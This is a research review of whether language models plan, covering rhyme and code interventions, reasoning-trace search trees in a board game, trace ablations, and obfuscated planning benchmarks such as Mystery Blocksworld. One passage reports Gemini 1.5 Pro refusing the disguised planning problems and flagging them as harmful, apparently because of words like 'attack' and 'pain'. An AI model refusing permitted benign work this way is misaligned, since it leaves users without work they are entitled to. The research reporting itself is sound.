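Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan. They calculated the difference between the average activations for first lines with one rhyme and those with another, then added a scaled version of it to the activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. To test backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. The models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under the intervention gave similar results. In all 23 models, interventions on questions changed both the answer and the article before it.

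Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. Their interventions changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, while the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes about 60% of the time. But the words before the rhyme didn't make the new ending easier to reach. The models usually started the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line caused the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line.

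The two studies tested backward planning differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept the intervention in place while the model chose the last word, so the model could produce the new rhyme regardless of the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the intervention, which makes their test more sensitive. But in their test, a single word just before the rhyme scores the same as a line built around it. For example, "light" is an obvious ending after "bathed in golden".

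Both studies also contain signs of short-range planning. Two attention heads that carried the rhyme in Gemma-2 9B usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in larger Qwen models that prepared phrases such as "in the night". Most likely, many models prepare the last few words of a rhyme, while planning a whole line is much rarer. Preparing a stock phrase could also be case reuse, since the model may be recalling the phrase as a unit.

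#### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Most of Maar and colleagues' interventions worked best on the last word of the first line. Changing that word's activations is rather like changing the first line itself, so a model that made no plan and looked back only when it needed a rhyme would respond the same way as one that planned. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from earlier text.

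Ma and Rui compared the two places directly. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They then copied the activations at one position from the second run into the first and checked whether the model's next line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations in all layers.

| Model | Activations replaced at the last word | Activations replaced at the line break |
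| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B too, but replacing the activations there had almost no effect. This confirms Hanna and Ameisen's warning about probes. In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around the 30th of its 62 layers, and five attention heads carry most of it.

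Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines, although a separate experiment with more data gave the same overall result for the largest models. They also tested only the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because they recorded whether the rhyme changed but not whether the earlier words changed to suit it. Maar and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence. When they intervened at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2 9B, the words leading up to the rhyme also changed to suit it.

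### Planning and improvising in code

Writing code is closer to practical planning than writing a rhyme is, because an early choice can determine whether the program works. Nainani and colleagues applied their test to 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left the other 36 unclassified. In some of the unclassified tasks, the later token already appeared in the task, and in others, suppressing a feature made the model write nonsense.

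One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item. Python counts from zero, so the solution sorts by item 1. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens before the model wrote the "1", before it had written the comma that introduces the sorting instruction. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program then sorted by the wrong item. The comma was useful only because of what the model was going to write after it.

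Another example is less convincing. The task was to find a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, and the correct formula contains n + 2. Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for the "2" to a first-layer feature at the word "find". In such a request, "find" comes before "tetrahedral number", and a transformer's activations at a word depend only on the text up to that point. The feature can't have represented a plan for this formula, because the model hadn't yet read which number to find. It still passed both parts of the test, so a feature with only a general influence on the output can pass.

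Before instruction tuning, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 tasks where the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where the tuned version planned. On the tetrahedral task, the untuned model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature made the model write the correct program. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice between plans instead of creating the ability to plan. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers few tasks, and the 13 that involved planning may have been harder.

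### What determines how far a model looks ahead

The planned word is two tokens ahead in the article test, six in Claude's couplet and eight in the sorting program. The rhyme that Gemma-3-27B stores at the line break comes about eight tokens later on average. Couplets can't reveal a much longer range because the second line ends with the rhyme. On path-star graphs, the best result without written reasoning is seven or eight steps, but these are steps in a problem, not words in a reply. None of these experiments found an internal plan for a long sequence of actions.

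Larger models generally look ahead more reliably, but size alone doesn't explain the results. Llama-3 70B doesn't use the line break for rhymes, while the much smaller Gemma-2 9B does. On path-star graphs, GPT-4o could learn only two more steps than a model with 1.6 million parameters. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the kind of training matters too. Under teacher forcing, if a model predicts "a" where it needed "an", the training text supplies "an" before the next prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, which may encourage planning.

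No study here varied window length alone, but the indirect evidence suggests that it has little effect on latent planning. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B both have 128,000-token context windows, but only the larger model uses the line break. Xu and colleagues also found that models failed on graphs with just 13 nodes, which take up a tiny part of any modern window, but easily solved larger, shallower ones. A bigger window lets a model read more, but it doesn't add layers to the forward pass in which the model has to trace the path.

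A longer output window lets the model do some of that work in writing instead. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path back from the goal. After only 20 training updates, the models solved problems with 20 steps, the largest number tested.

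## Whether written lookahead decides the answer

On path-star graphs, each node a model writes is the starting point for its next lookup. The role of the text in an ordinary reasoning trace is less clear. A trace may go through moves, replies and counter-replies as a search would, while the model chooses its answer in some other way.

Researchers can test whether written lookahead decides the answer by changing the trace. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), if targeted changes reliably alter the answer, the trace is probably connected to the decision, but if the answer stays the same, the trace is weak evidence about the computation behind it. Reading the trace is a poor substitute for this test. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step influenced the answer and found that the text gave a fair indication of which steps had mattered in wrong responses,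 but hardly any in correct ones.

### Search trees from a board game

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a game called four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021), who used the game to study human planning, put the number of unfinished positions at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶. People have written far less about four-in-a-row than about chess, so a model has fewer remembered games to draw on.

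Chen and colleagues ran a tournament of 27 models, counting different effort settings as separate models. Each pair played four games. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 full traces.

GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree. The first level holds the model's candidate moves, the second holds its opponent's expected replies, and so on. The trees include only moves named in the text. To check the method, a person converted 140 of the traces by hand. The human's tree and GPT-5's tree were identical in 75% of cases and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%, and most of the mismatched trees differed only slightly.

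Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. Since the network was the same, the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement.

The improvement may not have come from looking further ahead. The average maximum depth was only 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. Earlier research estimated four to six for human players. When Chen and colleagues used breadth (the number of first moves considered) and depth together to predict win rates, only breadth was a significant predictor. This is a fairly weak test of depth, because there were only 14 models and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

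The human figures come from a different method, because researchers can't directly observe a player's search tree. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search program to people's moves and inferred search depth from the fitted program. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* gives the resulting average for practised players as about five moves, whereas beginners hardly look ahead at all. The figures for language models count only written lookahead, so they would miss any that occurs in the models' activations.

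### Two ways to choose from the same tree

A model might write down its opponent's replies and then ignore them when choosing a move. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared rules for choosing a move from a tree of possible moves and replies. Each rule scores positions with a formula that adds up the player's features, such as pieces near the centre and unblocked rows of two or three, and subtracts the opponent's. A myopic rule picks the move that leads immediately to the best-scoring position. A full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming each player chooses their own best move.

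Suppose a model considers two moves, A and B, and writes two replies to each. Move A builds a row of three, but one reply blocks the row and creates a threat.

| First move | Score after the move | Scores after the two replies | Value under the myopic rule | Value under the full-tree rule |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| A | 5 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 |

The myopic rule chooses A. The full-tree rule assumes the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the model, so it chooses B. A third rule mixes the two. For a position s with the opponent to move, it gives the value

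V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × min V(s′)

where h(s) is the position's own score, the minimum runs over the written replies s′, and γ lies between 0 and 1. In the example, A is worth 5 − 4γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so this rule prefers B only if γ is above two thirds.

Chen and colleagues made the chance of each move proportional to exp(V), which gives A a probability of 0.88 under the myopic rule and 0.27 under the full-tree rule. If the language model plays A, the myopic rule predicted the move better. For each language model and each rule, they chose the scoring formula's weights to make the model's actual moves as probable as possible. They left out one model because it produced too few usable trees.

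The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 remaining models. When only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512. In the mixed rule, γ was close to zero for every model. Chen and colleagues also simulated players that followed one rule or the other, and the method correctly identified both kinds of player for 12 of the 13 models' trees.

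The finding that deeper moves have no effect depends partly on the scoring formula. With a more general set of features, the myopic rule still fitted every model better, but γ was zero for only ten of them. It was 0.21 and 0.44 for the two versions of GPT-OSS-120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

Uneven trees may also have put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. If a model writes out the opponent's replies only to its favourite move, the rule scores that move after a reply and the other moves before one, which tends to make the favourite look worse.

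Myopic play in this sense still takes some account of the future. The scoring formula can store lookahead by penalising a position in which the opponent has three in a row, so a model that follows it will block the row without simulating the loss. The models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats also won more often.

### Deleting parts of the trace

The fitted rules show which moves correlate with which trees, but not whether the text causes the move. To test this, Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph with its candidate move and lookahead depth. The researchers then removed some paragraphs, gave each model the rest as its own reasoning, and asked for an immediate move. They limited the reply to 64 tokens, so the model couldn't redo the analysis.

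Removing the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often removing more text changed the move. A branch here is all the text about one candidate first move.

| Text removed, besides the final decision | First model | Second model | Third model |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| The largest branch the model didn't choose | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
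| The chosen branch | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The chosen branch, except its first-level analysis | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The chosen branch, except its first-level analysis and the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

So the trace affects the move. But restoring just the first-level paragraphs, which discuss the candidate move without simulating a reply, recovered almost all of the effect. Also restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's replies made a difference of at most 2.1 percentage points. Even with the whole branch removed, the models kept their move in about 40% to 68% of turns, presumably because the board and the rest of the trace still supported it.

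The experiment shows that the final choice hardly depends on whether the model can read the deeper text at that point, but it is weaker evidence about whether that text mattered earlier. A first-level paragraph could include a verdict such as "this move looks strong", which the model may have reached by considering the opponent's replies. Restoring that paragraph would then restore the move, even if the deeper analysis had produced the verdict. The experiment also restored replies only from paragraphs that dealt with nothing else, which excluded any that mixed the model's moves with its opponent's, as a longer line of play would.

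*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that removing or altering a single step of a reasoning trace rarely makes a difference, and attributes this to other steps that let the model recover the answer. Averages can also hide the few cases where lookahead matters. Most positions in a game may not need deep lookahead, but a model that used it on one turn in fifty could still win games that way.

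The study covers one game and models from 2025. Chen and colleagues couldn't examine the closed models, whose hidden traces might contain deeper search that does affect their moves.

They suggest three reasons why a model might write out deep lookahead and then ignore it. The network may be unable to carry values back through a long and scattered tree. It may have learned to react to obvious threats instead. Or ignoring deep predictions may be sensible because they are unreliable. If a model has a 90% chance of getting the board right after each imagined move, its prediction of the board five moves ahead is right only 59% of the time. A player who knew this should trust the first move or two and discount the rest. This doesn't explain why the model writes the deeper moves at all, but Chen and colleagues point out that models are under little pressure to drop reasoning that doesn't help.

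### Training on traces from the wrong problem

Other researchers have replaced the trace altogether. In one version of the maze experiments from Kambhampati's group, reported in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), each training example had a maze, the A* search trace of an unrelated maze, and then the correct path for the first maze. A network trained this way learns to write a trace unrelated to its problem.

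On one type of maze, networks trained only on the paths solved 10.0% of new problems, while those trained on correct traces solved 79.9% and those trained on wrong traces solved 83.3%. On a more open, cave-like type, networks trained on wrong traces solved 89.1%, against 56.2% for those trained on correct ones. Reinforcement learning raised the share of cave-like mazes solved by the network trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

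These networks can't have found their paths by following the searches written in their traces, because the traces described other mazes. They must have worked out the paths in their activations, with the irrelevant text helping in some other way. So a trace that looks exactly like A* is poor evidence that a network is running A*.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found a limit to this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a later study that Kambhampati co-wrote. They trained small networks on artificial school mathematics problems, in which each quantity depends on others and a program can check every written step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations. Some networks learned from correct traces, some from traces with shuffled words, and some from traces that belonged to other problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Always answering zero would score about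 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The network that wrote irrelevant traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. We would expect this if a network can handle a short chain of steps internally but needs to write down a longer one. The mazes may have been different because the answer to a maze is itself a written path, which records the network's progress. The answer to a school problem is a single number, so the network has to do all the work before writing it.

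The lightly shuffled traces all failed the checking program, yet they worked as well as correct ones. They still contained most of the right quantities in roughly the right order, so a trace can be useful without being a valid argument. Even the network trained on correct traces produced invalid traces for 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems. More than half of those invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which a reader could easily miss.

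Text with no content can also help. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gave models strings of dots, numbers or letters before the answer. On a simple addition task that also required recalling a fact, DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to about 72% with 100 to 500 of these fillers. Extra tokens let a network do more computation in parallel, but a fixed row of dots doesn't record intermediate results, so it can't replace the written states of a long search.

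### Where a written step does change the answer

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested whether models use the steps they write down when solving problems that require a chain of lookups. A problem might give the facts that Dax's tutor is Wim and Wim's neighbour is Pell, then ask for the neighbour of Dax's tutor. The actual problems used invented words and required two to six lookups, each of which the model had to write down.

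For every step, the researchers made a second version of the problem with one fact changed. They ran the model on it, then copied its activations at the changed step into the run on the original problem. If the model relied on that step, its final answer should switch to one particular name. With Qwen3-4B, the answer switched to that name 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations in a random place. Changing the fact in the prompt itself switched the answer 83% of the time, which is about the most influence any step could have.

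The figure for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% as chains grew from two lookups to six, so its longer chains mattered as much as its short ones. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% to 29.7%. Editing the written name gave higher figures for both models. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane argue that such edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps, because the model may be reacting to a visible inconsistency. The problems were also simple, with one chain to follow and no alternatives to compare.

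*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports a similar effect in two other tasks. Replacing an intermediate result changed the model's later steps to match, and usually changed the final answer as expected.

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires planning, provides comparable evidence. The player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* tested gpt-oss 20b and 120b on a version of the puzzle, and they solved about 95% of the problems at high effort. Their traces showed six main patterns, including systematic search and looking for an analogy. The researchers then edited the passages in which a model checked its own work, correcting some mistaken checks and corrupting some correct ones. Both kinds of edit affected whether the final solution was right. Checking a proposed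 move against the rules is part of planning, but a model could equally be checking a past case it had adapted.

A trace can also mix useful work with padding. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. In most traces, the model's confidence in its final answer jumped at a single sentence, often long before the end. Gemma 4 typically reached that point after 13–23% of its tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

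The researchers then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. Changing 20% of the numbers up to the jump left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model could still read the intact first part when the second was altered. But much of the later text was doubts and rechecks that hardly affected the answer. In many traces, the model made one or more confident guesses before the jump and later gave them up, and these traces were over twice as long as the others. These abandoned guesses are better evidence of weighing alternatives than the rechecking at the end.

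### Training a model to use its search

Models can also learn to write out a search in a form they can use. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained to write out chess positions as a tree and work back through it by the full-tree rule. The paper reports that the model played better with a larger search budget, up to four moves wide and two deep. In one position, it found a better move only after following its three best lines one step further. The deeper analysis affected its choice, an effect rarely seen in the models Chen and colleagues studied.

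In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to write out searches for three kinds of problem, including crossing a grid and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 94.9% of the grid problems and 85.9% of the Sokoban ones. In 94% of its grid failures and 71% of its Sokoban failures, the written search had found a way to the goal, but the model then wrote a wrong plan.

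The likely reason is that the trace listed each new state without saying which earlier state it came from. After some backtracking, the model had to work out which steps belonged to the successful branch. Kang and colleagues numbered every state and had the model write the number of the state it was continuing from. Success rose to 100% on the grid and 89.6% in Sokoban, and the model examined fewer states in both. When they also prevented illegal moves, the model solved 98.9% of the Sokoban problems, so most of the remaining failures had come from illegal moves.

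## Planning problems with the familiar words removed

A model that writes out a search may still get its best moves from memory. Words such as "block", "unstack" and "table" occur together in many solved problems, so they could help a model recall a plan to copy. Obfuscation removes these cues by replacing the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary ones while keeping its structure.

Replacing the familiar words in a planning problem makes no difference to a classical planner. It only checks whether the facts an action needs match facts in the current state, so any consistent set of names gives it the same states, moves and plans. A solver that depends on familiar wording should fail on the renamed problem.

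The best-known disguise is Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but gives its actions and facts unrelated names.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- |
| Pick up X | Attack X |
| Put down X | Succumb X |
| Unstack X from Y | Feast X from Y |
| Stack X on Y | Overcome X from Y |
| X is on the table | Planet X |
| Nothing is on X | Province X |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
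| The hand holds X | Pain X |
| X is on Y | X craves Y |

In this version, the solution to the three-block problem is to feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A and overcome A from B.

The new names have to be the same in the goal and the rules. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes household tasks in which the two sometimes used different words. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved all 59 tasks whose goal terms appeared in the rules and none of the other 75. A planning system built on the language model Qwen3-32B solved 98.5% of the tasks. Knowing what words mean helps when the wording differs, but that knowledge is useless or even harmful when the names are consistently obfuscated.

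### Early models and o1

Kambhampati's group took the idea of disguising planning problems from one by Drew McDermott, as they explain in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-3 solved none of their 600 problems with misleading words and one of 600 with random names. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) included both kinds of disguise in *PlanBench*, a standard set of tests.

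By 2024, models had become much better at the ordinary problems, which have three to five blocks, but had hardly improved on the disguised ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ten models that didn't write long reasoning traces. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no model solved even 5% of the disguised ones (Mystery Blocksworld). Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the disguised problems and flagged them as harmful, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

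GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems when the researchers gave it a dictionary from the strange names to the ordinary ones, so failing to recognise the problems wasn't its only difficulty. It could have translated each problem, solved it with the ordinary names and translated the plan back, which should have brought it closer to the roughly 34% it managed on the ordinary problems.

An experiment in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) gives a clearer sign of case reuse. A language model trained to write plans, but never on Mystery Blocksworld, produced no valid plans for the disguised problems. It tended to write ordinary Blocksworld actions instead of following the new rules, often in a sequence that would have been legal in the original problem. A model searching badly under the new rules would have made different mistakes.

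OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to do well with the familiar words replaced. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. The prompt for the random strings also had a different format, so the names may not explain all of the drop from 52.8% to 37.3%. Fast Downward solved every problem in all three versions, in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took between 40 and 111 seconds on average.

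Even with ordinary names, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. The researchers also made 100 small problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. The model correctly called 27% of them unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54%. A complete search would have checked every arrangement and stopped without producing a plan.

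### 360 new problems

The models of 2025 and 2026 did far better on much harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 45 newly generated problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a short list of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a standard program checked its plans.

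Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The best, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 of the 360 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 with ordinary names and 231 when random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Did Gemini recognise the disguised domain? |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | --- |
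| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (painting a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
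| **Total** | **234** | **245** | **231** | |

Older models lost more from the disguise. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to 0.

The last column of the table comes from Gemini's reasoning traces. In four domains, the model identified the problem from its structure, for example by noticing that rules about pushing things around a grid described Sokoban. Recognising a domain could have let it reuse what it knew about that domain. If it had relied on this, its total should have fallen more in the four domains it didn't recognise. Its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

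The comparison is rough because the groups contain different kinds of problem and each model tried each problem only once. Floortile alone lost seven problems, while Transport gained four.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, and some traces reached its 65,536-token limit. It may have needed the extra tokens to work out what each name meant. Random strings also tend to take more tokens than ordinary words, so the same reasoning would produce a longer trace. Some of the failures with random names may therefore have happened because the model ran out of tokens.

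The overall win over the planners depends on two domains. Gemini solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner combined, but 25 fewer in the other six. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, for example, an agent that picks up every spanner on its way to the gate will have what it needs, so a simple rule can replace a search. The planners also needed far less hardware, using one processor core each, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-card memory.

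### Renaming a little at a time

A later study, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), found a much larger effect from obfuscation than Corrêa and colleagues did for Gemini. It replaced increasing shares of the action and fact names in Blocksworld. The model solved 67.5% of problems with the ordinary names, 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all. The model always attempted a plan, so the drop came entirely from badly written or illegal actions.

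Qwen2.5-72B was tested on the same 40 problems at each level, and the number it solved fell from 27 to 16. The 95% confidence intervals for the first and last levels, 52–80% and 26–55%, overlap slightly. Comparing the results problem by problem would be a stronger test. On separate samples of 40, the same model solved 30% of the ordinary problems and 35% of the renamed ones. Those samples contained different problems, but they show how much scores can vary with only 40 problems.

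The disguise also left clues. The sample prompt for the fully renamed problems still has a comment that calls it a "Blocks planning domain".

The contrast with Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably due mainly to the model and its token limit. Qwen2.5-72B is an older model that doesn't write long reasoning traces, and it had to fit its reasoning and plan into 2,048 tokens, while Gemini could write up to 65,536 reasoning tokens. Qwen's problems had at most eight blocks and plans of at most 12 steps. They were much easier than those of Corrêa and colleagues, so their difficulty can't explain the larger drop. Qwen lost 41% of its successes, the same share as DeepSeek-R1 lost on the harder problems, while Gemini lost 6%.

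### How a model learns the new names

Token limits matter because a reasoning model can write much more when the familiar names are removed. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested QwQ-32B on 300 four-block problems. It solved 96% with ordinary names, using an average of 3,633 tokens, and 35% in Mystery Blocksworld, using an average of 16,186. Qwen2.5-72B's limit in the renaming experiment was about an eighth of the Mystery Blocksworld average.

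Accuracy on the same problems ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 disguises, depending on the names used. It was lowest when the names suggested opposites, such as "open" and "close", or belonged to another familiar activity, such as gardening or a court case. Names with nothing in common were easier. Misleading words therefore remove helpful associations and also add wrong ones, so a model could do badly on one disguise and still be able to plan.

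Surprisingly, when given random strings in place of the familiar words, QwQ-32B recognised the problem as Blocksworld, matched the strings to the usual actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included a version of this test.

With the other disguises, the model seemed to learn what the action names meant as it wrote. The researchers averaged its activations at each action name and compared them across disguises. After about 7,000 tokens, the activations for "attack", which stood for "pick up", had become much more like those for the words that replaced "pick up" in other disguises. Around the same point, the model usually moved from examining single actions to putting them into sequences.

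To test whether this mattered, they inserted the averaged activations from successful traces early in the traces of new problems. Accuracy rose, by up to about 10 percentage points for some disguises. Activations averaged over all the disguises helped more than those from the disguise in use, which suggests the activations represented an action's role and not just its name. Most effects were small, though. Subtracting the learned activations lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points more than a control did, and even adding random noise to the early layers helped, perhaps because it weakened the misleading meanings.

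So a long output can help a model by giving it time to learn what the terms of a problem mean. Learning the terms is neither search nor case reuse, and it doesn't produce a plan, but it makes both search and case reuse easier.

### What stays the same under new names

Obfuscation tests whether a model depends on particular words. The leading models now mostly don't, so the simplest version of Kambhampati's retrieval argument no longer fits them. But once a model has worked out that "attack" does what "pick up" did, it can still reuse a past case with the same structure, even if its trace doesn't mention Blocksworld.

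A model may also know a general method. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by first putting every block on the table, a rule that works whatever names the problem uses. High scores on obfuscated Blocksworld could therefore come from planning in the strict sense, reuse of an abstract case, or stored lookahead.

Plan length can help separate these possibilities. Putting every block on the table gives a valid plan, but often a longer one than necessary. A model that regularly finds the shortest plan must use a better method or compare alternatives.

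### Shortest plans and a version without blocks

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study from April 2026, tested Gemini 3 Pro on this. The model had to dig certain blocks out of existing towers and stack them into a new one. In most of the problems, no two of the wanted blocks shared a tower, and the bottom block of the new tower already stood on the table. The length of the shortest plan is then

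C = 2 × Σ depth(b) + 2 × (n − 1)

where n is the number of wanted blocks, depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of wanted block b, and the sum runs over all of them. Each covering block takes two actions to move to the table, and each wanted block except the bottom one takes two actions to stack. If three wanted blocks have three, none and two blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions.

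To remove the familiar wording, Bohnet and colleagues also turned each problem into a graph. The table became a root node, each tower a chain of nodes from it, and the hand a "transfer node" that could hold one node at a time. The model had to detach and attach nodes until the graph contained the required links. This disguises the problem more than renaming its parts does, because it also hides the picture of towers and gravity. The graph version resembles the path-star problem, since the model has to find the right chain and trace it to its end.

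The paper concludes that Gemini followed the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision". The counts in its appendix are more mixed.

| What grows from problem to problem | Problems | Valid plans by Gemini | Shortest possible | Valid plans by Gemini, graph version | Shortest possible, graph version | Valid plans by LAMA |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Height of towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 2 |
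| Number of towers, one wanted block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Height, number of towers and wanted blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Number of towers, two wanted blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | not tested | not tested | 10 |

With the ordinary wording, Gemini solved 61 of the 174 problems (35%), and 43 of those plans were as short as possible. "Near-perfect" is fair for only two of the four sets, and only if we leave out the failures. The main text also gives a success rate of about 58% for both sets in which only the number of towers grows, but the appendix figures give 33% and 36%. Still, many of the problems were very large, and Gemini's longest valid plan had more than 700 steps.

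Gemini tried 124 problems in both forms and solved 43 with blocks and 41 as graphs, though often not the same ones. In the set where everything grows, it solved six graph problems larger than any it could solve with blocks, but failed on the smallest. Familiar wording therefore can't have been the main source of its success. Gemini could still have reused a method, however, because the graph prompt included a solved example and clearing a chain from its end works equally well in both versions.

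#### The 60-second limit

The classical planners did poorly in the comparison, but Bohnet and colleagues gave each one only 60 seconds per problem. LAMA, a planner that first looks for any valid plan, solved 24 of the 174 problems. An A* search that guarantees the shortest plan solved one according to the appendix, but none according to the main text. Corrêa and colleagues gave LAMA 30 minutes per problem, and it solved 28 of their 45 Blocksworld problems. LAMA also uses any time left after finding a plan to improve it, so a short limit can result in longer plans too.

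Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan. At that rate, a 500-step plan would take about 23,500 tokens, or nearly four minutes at 100 tokens a second. The results therefore show that general search does badly on these problems within a minute, but not that it would still fail with more time. A short program written for these problems could solve all of the first three sets almost instantly by clearing each block it needs and stacking it.

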